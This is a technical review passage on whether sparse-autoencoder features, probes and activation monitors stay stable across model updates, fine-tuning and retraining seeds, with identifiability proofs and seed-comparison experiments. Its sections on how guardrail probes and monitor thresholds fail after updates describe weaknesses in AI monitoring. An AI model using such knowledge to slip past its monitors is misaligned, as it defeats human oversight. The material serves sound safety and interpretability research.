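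The correction was applied to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Linear CKA, a popular measure, compares the similarities among all the inputs in one network with those in the other. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable networks matched each other better in which inputs were close together, but not in how close those inputs were.

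Nearest neighbours differ from linear CKA in two ways, because they are local and because they ignore distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these explanations on the same 204 pairs. They linked all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and counted how many connections the two networks shared. This measure covers the whole space but ignores distances, and it too rose with ability after the correction. They then gave each shared neighbour or connection less credit the more its length differed between the networks. A tolerance setting controls how strict this is:

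| Tolerance | Credit if a length differs by 10 per cent | Neighbour agreement left | Connection agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable because a stricter test can only lower the score. More importantly, You and colleagues found that agreement depended less on the models' ability as the test became stricter. As networks become more able, they agree more on which inputs are related, but their agreement on exact distances increases much less.

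An engineer might therefore store texts that activate an unnamed feature and use them to recognise the same category in another network. A numerical limit such as "below a strength of 2" is harder to transfer, because it depends on lengths in activation space, which the networks mostly do not share.

### Similar feature spaces can still lack the feature a rule needs

Those studies compare how networks arrange inputs. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features themselves in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same texts through two language models and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models.

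As with inputs, the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two models from Google, were more alike in the overall arrangement of their features than in the distances between them. SVCCA, which measures how well two sets of directions line up after the best linear adjustment, gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A score based on the distances between features was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero.

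These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20 per cent of the pairs, and only 7 per cent in a comparison of two Llama models. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, and pairs in which several features shared one partner. They also kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword among the five tokens that activated each most strongly. A feature with no characteristic words would fail that test, so the selection favours features that people can name, and the high scores are weak evidence about the rest. Results varied even among nameable features. A group of features about countries scored 0.72 in one pair of small models but 0.39 in a pair of Gemma models, which was not significantly above chance.

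The project page for *Geometric Feature Invariance in SAEs* (Krampis, Williams-King and Chanin) lists as a key assumption that geometric similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" for carrying interpretations from one model to another. If only a fifth of the features have a good partner in the other model, a high similarity score for the two feature spaces can't guarantee that a particular feature's interpretation carries over. The assumption looks more plausible for two versions of the same model, which start from the same weights and usually keep the same coordinates.

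### Following a feature through further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 2,000 examples of logical inference and compared its activations before and after. In a late layer, the two sets of activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Chopra then passed both sets through the same SAE, trained on the original model, and the resulting lists of feature strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.557.

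The two numbers are compatible, because a cosine of 0.96 still allows a lot of change. Two activations of length 1 at that cosine differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. If an activation is the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles, each feature has a length of only 0.1, so the change is nearly three times as large as any one feature. Tsatsos (2026) also notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a cosine between raw activations. Chopra's lower number may overstate how much the model's concepts changed, because an SAE trained on the original model may misread the new activations.

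*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which follows models through repeated rounds of training on generated text, reports the opposite outcome. In a Gemma model, an SAE became much worse at reconstructing the activations, especially in deeper layers, but tests of what the features could still detect or change showed smaller and less consistent damage. A measurement of the whole space can therefore understate or overstate the damage to individual features, so an engineer has to check the particular feature that a rule uses.

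Fine-tuning seems to change existing features more than it creates new ones. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tracking how existing features drift may explain the effects of fine-tuning better than searching for new ones. According to Tsatsos's summary of the measurements on three model families, SAEs trained on the original models reconstructed the chat versions' activations 7 to 8 per cent worse, and the original features stayed relevant but fired in different patterns. If a rule relies on a feature, drift could be harder to notice than disappearance, because the feature would still become active, but on different inputs.

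The damage may be limited to certain features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features tied to specific abilities. That would leave most rules intact after any one update. But an engineer cannot assume that training leaves unrelated features unchanged. Of the ten features that Chopra found most disrupted in a late layer after training on logical inference, four concerned computer code, although ten features is a tiny sample.

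Features can change more during a model's original training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one dictionary for several versions of a model. As training went on, more abstract features, such as detectors for grammatical categories, replaced detectors for particular tokens. Low-level features and those the researchers could not interpret tended to fade. This might mean that unnamed features don't last as long as named ones, but the observation comes from a handful of features that ranked highest or lowest on a measure of causal effect.

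Crosscoders also offer a way to follow a feature without describing it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching separately trained dictionaries is error-prone, and instead uses one shared dictionary for the weights that turn activations into scores for each possible next token. Every feature keeps the same index throughout training but has a separate direction for each saved version of the model. A rule could refer to a feature by its index and use the direction for the current version. However, an engineer who trains a new dictionary to include a later version still has to match its features to the old ones.

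Developers could also try to preserve features during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a penalty for adding or removing features and tests it on a model that links images to text. The penalty preserved more of the original features than an ordinary limit on changes to the weights, but training still made some features more important and others less. In one case, the fine-tuned model corrected its answer by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature and weakening, but not removing, a "schooner" feature. A rule could still refer to either feature, but its numerical limit might no longer be right.

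### Directions that survive and limits that fail

The most direct evidence about updates comes from probes. A probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and then use to score new activations. Unlike an unnamed feature, a probe starts from a human category, but a rule over either one depends on a fixed direction and a threshold. Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one.

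Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to distinguish two kinds of request in two language models, updated the models in 12 ways and applied the old probes. Storing the weights with fewer bits lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 per cent of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the updated models usually still represented the distinction, but along a different direction.

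Tsatsos got a more reassuring result with probes for harmful requests. Training four base models into chat or reasoning models rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. But the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main set of test prompts, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so any part of the rotation at right angles to that direction does not affect it.

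The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that contain the same alarming words. The XSTest probes were also the most stable in Duan's experiments, with large drops in only 8 per cent of tests, compared with 57 per cent for probes that detect personal information. A direction's stability seems to depend heavily on what it tracks, so an engineer cannot assume that an unnamed direction will be stable.

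Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, most of them based on arbitrary groupings of the prompts. The training that produced the reasoning models rotated these by similar amounts. Evidently, a direction can rotate this way without having a meaning that people can name. A rotation of 35 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.82, so a matching test with the usual threshold of 0.7 would still pair the old direction with the new one.

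Engineers can correct for such movement without knowing what a direction means. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map between the two sets of activations. This repaired all 111 of the failed probes that needed it. The shared texts play the same role as the shared actions and sensor readings in de Blanc's procedure. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its relation to a set of shared anchor examples. This fits the finding that relations among inputs match better across networks than exact positions do.

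Repairing a probe's direction does not guarantee that its old threshold still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, yet the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 cases. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same, but prompts that were just below the threshold are now above it.

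The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from one of two rounds of tests. The rounds differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so 10 in 18 is not a general failure rate. Fitting a map between the old and new activations, as Duan did, preserved the AUC but often failed to restore the false-alarm rate. Across the 27 cases that Shire and Kim examined, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one type of map and in 13 cases with another.

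A simpler repair worked better. Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold until the probe again flagged 1 per cent of them. In the first round of tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. An engineer could do the same for an unnamed feature with a trusted set, meaning inputs on which people assume the model behaves acceptably. But this repair controls only false alarms. To check that the rule still catches the behaviour that justified it, the engineer needs examples of that behaviour, and there may be none for a feature that nobody understands.

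## Proofs about when unsupervised features are unique

Engineers can keep a rule attached to a feature only after a training run has found that feature. Another run might reconstruct the same activations equally well from different features. Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from order and scale. If a feature is not identifiable, a rule written over it may depend on chance differences between training runs rather than on anything in the model.

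### Rotations that fit the data equally well

Researchers in independent component analysis worked on this question long before sparse autoencoders existed. They assume that each observation is a mixture of hidden sources that vary independently, and try to recover the sources from the mixtures. In the simplest version, X = AZ, where X is the observation, Z lists the strengths of the sources, and each column of A is the direction of one source.

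Suppose the strengths of two sources follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of equal width. Plotted against each other, the strengths form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that the sources can therefore be rotated arbitrarily without changing the distribution of the observations. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data as well as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and more data would not help distinguish them. If the sources are not Gaussian, the cloud has corners or arms, so a rotation changes it, and under suitable assumptions the directions can be recovered, according to the classical theorems.

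This solution works only for linear mixtures. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. For example, suppose we have the heights and weights of many adults, and we replace each person's weight with their rank among people of the same height, so that someone heavier than 90 per cent of those people gets a rank of 0.9. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so rank is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. Height and rank therefore pass as two independent hidden sources. Starting from weight instead would give a different pair, weight and each person's height rank among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it "absurd" that any observed variable could count as an independent component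 in this way.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues showed how this limits learning methods. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one hidden factor. For any set of independent factors, they constructed another set that produces exactly the same data, in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. A method that sees only the data produces the same representation in both cases, so that representation can't be disentangled for both sets. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

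The proof covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues say that it doesn't make the task impossible in practice. The structure of real data may favour one solution, and so may the training method. Nobody has proved that the favoured solution matches the factors a language model uses. If it doesn't, a rule can safely refer only to quantities that all the solutions share. In the round cloud, a rule could refer to a point's distance from the centre, which is the same whichever axes one picks, but not to its strength along one axis.

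### What sparsity adds

Training a sparse autoencoder to use few active features can distinguish the original features from a rotated version of them. If only one of the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) is active at a time, the rotated pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) needs two features for every point, so the original pair is sparser.

Another difficulty is that the same activation may have several sparse descriptions when a dictionary has more features than dimensions. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), one can make the activation (1.4, 1.4) from different pairs of features, such as 1.4 units each of the first two or 1 unit each of the last two.

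Mathematicians rule this out by requiring the directions to be well separated. A dictionary's coherence is the largest cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign. Low coherence means that no two features are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition, which covers larger groups of features. It requires that whenever only a few features are active, the squared length of the activation is close to the sum of the squared strengths:

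(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

Here z is the list of strengths, D contains the directions, and δ is the permitted deviation. For perpendicular directions, δ is 0. For the matching pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), strengths of 1 and −1 give the activation (−0.2, 0.2). Its squared length is 0.08, while the squared strengths sum to 2, so δ must be at least 0.96.

If the property holds for groups of 2k features with δ below 1, each activation comes from at most one list of strengths with k or fewer active features. Suppose two such lists give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and produces an activation of zero. Under the property, only a list of zeros can do that, so the two lists are identical.

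Nobody can check the property directly for a realistic dictionary, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096, and any of those groups could violate it.

### A smaller dictionary needs twice as many active features

Even if a dictionary gives each activation only one description, a completely different dictionary might describe the same activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a theorem about this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations come exactly from a dictionary of M features, which they call atomic, with at most K active on any input. They also assume that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property and that its features occur in sufficiently rich combinations.

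Suppose a second dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly and has well-separated directions. If it contains M features and never has more than K active on any input, it is the original dictionary in a different order. It must have at least K features active on some input, and at least 2K if it contains fewer than M features.

For example, suppose the atomic features are the vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) in the plane, and only one is active at a time. A dictionary that contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct every input, but it needs two features whenever the original dictionary uses only (0.6, 0.8).

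The proof pairs up the features of the two dictionaries. Any K atomic features span a space of K dimensions. Richness means that finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces cannot contain all of the model's activations in this space. The rival dictionary has only finitely many combinations of features, so the span of one combination must contain the whole space. That combination must have at least K features, because fewer than K features cannot span K dimensions.

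Each atomic direction is therefore a sum of some rival features, and we say the atomic feature is linked to those rival features. Any group of up to 2K atomic features is linked to at least as many rival features, since independent directions can't be built from fewer features than there are directions. If the rival dictionary never has more than 2K − 1 features active, any group of up to K atomic features is linked to at most 2K − 1 rival features, because one combination covers the whole group.

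By Hall's marriage theorem, every atomic feature can have its own partner among the rival features it is linked to if every group of atomic features is linked to at least as many rival features as the group has members. Suppose some group breaks this condition. The smallest such group has at least 2K + 1 members. Peng and colleagues show that one can connect 2K + 1 of them in a tree with 2K branches, where each branch stands for a different rival feature that both its ends share. Colour these members alternately black and white along the branches. One colour has at most K members, but every branch touches one of them, so the members of that colour are linked to at least 2K rival features, which contradicts the limit of 2K − 1. Every atomic feature therefore has its own partner, and the rival dictionary contains at least M features.

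The theorem doesn't use names, so it applies equally to features that people can describe and features that they can't. Its weak point is the assumption that atomic features exist, which Peng and colleagues say they have not proved. They add that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which real SAEs do not achieve, though a companion result called the recovery principle covers smaller, approximate dictionaries. Finally, the theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that are larger and also have more features active, such as one that replaces every atomic feature with two directions that add up to it.

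Richness is also a demanding condition, because every set of K features has to occur together in a wide range of proportions. If trees and sidewalks always appeared with equal strength, we could not tell from the data whether there were two features or one feature for a tree beside a sidewalk. The theorem describes an idealised model, since no language model with a limited input length can strictly meet the condition when K is 2 or more. Such a model accepts only finitely many texts, and each text supplies only one set of proportions.

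Richness fails more seriously when one feature implies another. If a "dog" feature is active only when a "pet" feature is, the same activation has many descriptions:

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λ z_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λ a_pet)

If "pet" has a strength of 3 and "dog" has a strength of 2, setting λ to 1 changes the strength of "pet" to 5. A rule that limits "pet" to 4 would then raise an alarm under one description but not the other. However, Peng and colleagues point out that each feature is active on the same inputs under both descriptions. When one feature implies another, it is therefore safer for a rule to refer to whether a feature is active than to its strength or exact direction.

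### Why retrained autoencoders can still disagree

An engineer cannot inspect a model's atomic features, if it has any, but can train an SAE twice and compare the results. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use this comparison to define when an SAE is nearly identifiable: independent runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same directions, and nearly the same strengths on every input, apart from order and sign.

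They say that standard SAEs have three problems. These SAEs allow only positive strengths, so a dictionary often contains both a direction and its near-opposite, which makes its coherence close to 1. Little is known about whether training separates the directions well enough for the strengths to be unique. The encoder may also be too simple to find the right strengths, even with the right dictionary.

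Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and rebuild every activation equally well but still activate different features, as in the two descriptions of (1.4, 1.4). A rule should therefore store both a feature's direction and the encoder that determines when the feature is active.

The researchers made three changes to a standard top-k SAE. They allowed negative strengths and kept the k strengths with the largest absolute values. They added a training penalty for poor separation among features that are likely to be active together. They also tried an encoder that refines its output in five steps. Negative strengths would affect how engineers write rules, because a limit of "below 2" would allow a strength of −10.

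Nelson and colleagues then proved that SAEs are nearly identifiable under a milder version of the restricted isometry property, one that only has to hold for combinations of features that occur in the data. The proof also assumes that no two features always occur together, that feature strengths vary enough, and that the reconstruction error is small. When the researchers later rewrote the proof for the proof checker Lean, they found their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and strengthened it.

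Real SAEs are far from meeting the assumption about error. For activations of length 1 with 40 active features, the proof requires an error below 0.7 per cent of an activation's length on every input, even if the directions are perfectly separated. The most accurate SAE the researchers trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of about 38 per cent. The theorem may explain what makes an SAE more stable, but it doesn't guarantee that any SAE in the study is stable.

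The experiments used dictionaries of 4,096 features on artificial data with known features, on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. For each pair of runs with different seeds, the researchers matched the features and measured the overlap between those active on the same input. An overlap of 1 means both runs activated the same features.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
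| Standard top-k | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With negative strengths and separation penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With all three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On the simpler of two artificial data sets, shown here, the three changes together made the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative strengths helped most. With 40 features active in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of them match, and 0.631 means about 31. Even at 0.631, a rule over a typical active feature would miss its target about a quarter of the time if an engineer replaced the SAE with one from another run.

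The five-step encoder made real SAEs less stable even though it gave the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and say the dictionaries may also be too small. They do not claim that they recovered a model's true features or that stability extends beyond the kind of data used in training. This last limit matters for safety because the inputs a rule most needs to catch may be unusual. For now, an engineer can safely refer to a feature of one frozen SAE attached to one frozen network, without assuming that another team would find the same feature.

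### Concepts that fill more than one direction

Two different sets of features can be equally correct if a concept occupies several dimensions, although Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs cannot both be correct if they give different accounts of a model's mechanism. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as days of the week, temperatures and colours in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for each concept lie along a curved, low-dimensional shape called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers moved an activation from the "Wednesday" part of the loop towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

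Suppose such a loop is a circle in a plane. Four features that point right, up, left and down can rebuild every point on it with at most two active at a time. Four features that point along the diagonals can do the same. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries also have the same average penalty, so sparsity no longer distinguishes one from its rotated version. An SAE with more features could instead cover the circle with seven narrow features, one for each day. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and suggest that it explains some of the disagreement between training runs.

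They prove that under certain conditions a small, fixed group of features captures the whole shape. If the shape lies in a space of k dimensions, the dictionary must have a coherence below 1/(2k − 1) and contain k features that span the space. In a plane, that means the cosine between any two features must be below 1/3. Seven evenly spaced day features break this condition, because neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62. The theorem also concerns an ideal method of finding the strengths, which a trained encoder may not match.

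In practice, the five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B spread each concept over many more features than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of these SAEs had no single feature that represented the year. Instead, some features responded to the final digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

If a concept is a plane rather than a direction, a rule can refer to the plane, because the component of an activation in that plane has the same length whichever axes an SAE has found. To single out one region, such as "Wednesday", the engineer could store some typical activations from it and raise an alarm when a new one comes close to them in the plane. This requires no name, but the engineer needs a way to find which features belong together. Cosine similarity is a poor guide, because features that span a plane may be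 at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues had more success by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Their method also found a shape nobody had looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. But they consider this kind of grouping unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

Bhalla and colleagues use the working assumption that a model's activations are sums of such shapes, but this has not been proven to hold generally. Peng and colleagues offer another explanation, in which atomic features that tend to be active together produce curved shapes even if their directions are unrelated. The two views are hard to tell apart in the most important case. If only neighbouring days are ever active together, richness fails for the day features, and we cannot use the uniqueness theorem to determine whether they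 are atomic.

### Singling out features by their effect on behaviour

Assumptions about behaviour can also make features unique. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort a model's responses into classes, such as likely and unlikely refusals. They assume that for every concept, some pair of classes differs in that concept alone, and that the concepts affect the class probabilities in a roughly linear way. Under these assumptions, their method provably recovers the concepts up to order and scale. In tests with two artificial factors, the recovered features had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 for an ordinary autoencoder.

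Goyal and colleagues could not verify the assumption about pairs of classes when they studied real refusals. If it fails, a rule can still refer to the classes of behaviour, which engineers can observe. The method needs no names for the concepts, but someone has to decide which differences in behaviour to explain. A dangerous feature that affects none of the chosen classes would not appear in the results.

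## Experiments that retrain the dictionary with new random seeds

Nelson and colleagues compared training runs in pairs, and other researchers have made such comparisons on a larger scale. These experiments change only the seed and keep the network, the training text and the settings the same. If a feature turns up in nearly every run, a rule written over it will probably survive the next retraining, whether or not anyone can name the feature.

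### Two runs on the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched features across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the decoder's directions and once on the encoder's reading weights. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

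By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent.

The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M, for a total of nine. About 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Together, the nine dictionaries held about 100,000 features that appeared in only one dictionary, three times the size of any single dictionary. The share of features unique to one dictionary fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. This makes a complete list of features seem less likely, because each new run adds entries.

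Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature with a good description may still not reappear when the dictionary is retrained. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted which of 200 texts would activate the feature. Features shared by more runs had better descriptions on average, with many exceptions. One feature in the first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the second run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

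### How often each feature comes back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature in a dictionary reappears in independently trained dictionaries. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, on a middle layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a match, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own.

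The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. About 52 per cent had a rate of at least 0.95, which the researchers call stable, and about 10 per cent had a rate of at most 0.05, which they call unstable. As the researchers increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 per cent.

Suppose a rule limits 20 features, and each has a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in a retrained dictionary, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 reappear is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, and on average five are missing. If each feature had a 95 per cent chance of reappearing, the chance of recovering all 20 would be 36 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each feature would need about a 99.5 per cent chance.

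The engineer's choice of features therefore matters a lot. If 10 per cent of a dictionary's features are unstable, a random set of 20 will include at least one of them 88 per cent of the time. An engineer who knew the rates could avoid the unstable features, but few people can afford to train 96 dictionaries to find out.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted feature stability from a single run. They trained three SAEs on Pythia 70M and called a feature stable if both other runs had a match for it, and unstable if neither did. They then used a simple classifier to separate the two groups based on six measurements from one run, such as how often the feature is active and how much worse the reconstruction becomes without it. The classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 per cent of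 the time, compared with 61 per cent when using only how often the feature is active.

The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to rotate the features without harming the reconstruction. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates showed almost no correlation. This is evidence against the explanation that crowded features are easier to match only because there are more directions nearby.

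None of the six measurements uses a label, so an engineer could apply the classifier to unnamed features. Somebody must first train several dictionaries on at least one model to supply the examples. Using the classifier on a different model family can also require rescaling the measurements. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M and applied to GPT-2 ranked pairs correctly 77 per cent of the time when the researchers first rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's ranges. Without rescaling, it was correct 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

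### What stable and unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter in GPT-2 by setting some of them to zero and letting the model continue from the altered reconstruction. Stable features are active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

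This suggests that a rule over stable features covers most of what the layer does on ordinary text. But safety rules often concern rare events. A feature active only on requests for a nerve agent might affect one token in a million. Removing it would barely change the average error, even if the model could not answer those requests without it. So the masking tests don't show that unstable features are harmless.

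Stable and unstable features also differ in how they are described. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 32.0 per cent of those of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

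These word counts leave out the features of most interest here, those whose descriptions predicted their activity poorly. About 8,500 features, or 52 per cent of the dictionary, were stable, meaning they came back in nearly every run. The researchers counted words only in the 6,547 good descriptions of stable features. If they tried to describe every feature, roughly 2,000 stable features had no good description. Some of these may be real categories without a name. Others may lack a good description only because Qwen3-32B, the model that wrote the descriptions, was too weak, and a stronger model might describe them.

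High reappearance rates also seem to require a network that has learned something. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated. Many of the random network's features still received descriptions that scored highly, so checking descriptions alone would have missed the problem that the reappearance test revealed without using names.

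But a high rate doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. All 96 runs used the same training method on the same activations, so any distortion from the method could appear in all of them. A high rate makes a feature easier to refer to, but the engineer still needs to test what the feature does.

### Why the percentages differ

The three studies report very different levels of agreement, partly because they count different things.

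| Study | Network | Dictionary size | What a feature needs in order to count | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
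| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 3.4% |

The 42 per cent for Pythia 160M is best compared with the average rate of 75 per cent for GPT-2, because both measure the chance that a given feature appears in one other run. The gap between the two models is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

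One-to-one pairing explains little of this, because both teams got almost the same result when they let several features share one nearest neighbour. Requiring the encoder to match as well as the decoder can only lower the count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count based on decoders alone and a strict count based on both encoders and decoders, so readers can see how much the choice matters. The strict count is more relevant to safety rules because the encoder determines when a feature is active, and therefore when a rule raises an alarm.

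Average similarity can also make agreement look higher than a count of matches would. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prioritise consistency between runs, and shows that top-k SAEs on a language model can reach an average similarity of 0.80 with suitable design choices. That average doesn't show how many features an engineer could find again. If 70 per cent of features had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but 30 per cent of features would have no match.

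In some networks, comparing feature directions misses most of the similarity between seeds. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on small networks that solve equations from physics. Matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. But each feature had a counterpart in the other run that was active in much the same places, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. These networks have 128 units per layer, but their activations vary along only about three to six dimensions, so very different directions can produce the same feature activations. Part of the correlation may be chance, because each feature's match was picked from 512 candidates and most of the activation patterns were smooth. Still, the result is another reason to store an unnamed feature's direction together with inputs that activate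 it.

Even when features from two runs match well in direction, they may affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes an output test, which compares the effects of removing a feature and removing its match from the other run. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. If a rule blocks a feature rather than only monitoring it, the feature's replacement should pass this test as well as match in direction.

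Stability across seeds also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and those with more active features. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent. Lim and colleagues saw a much sharper change on Pythia 70M, where the stable share fell from 64 per cent at k = 64 to 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3.4 per cent at k = 256.

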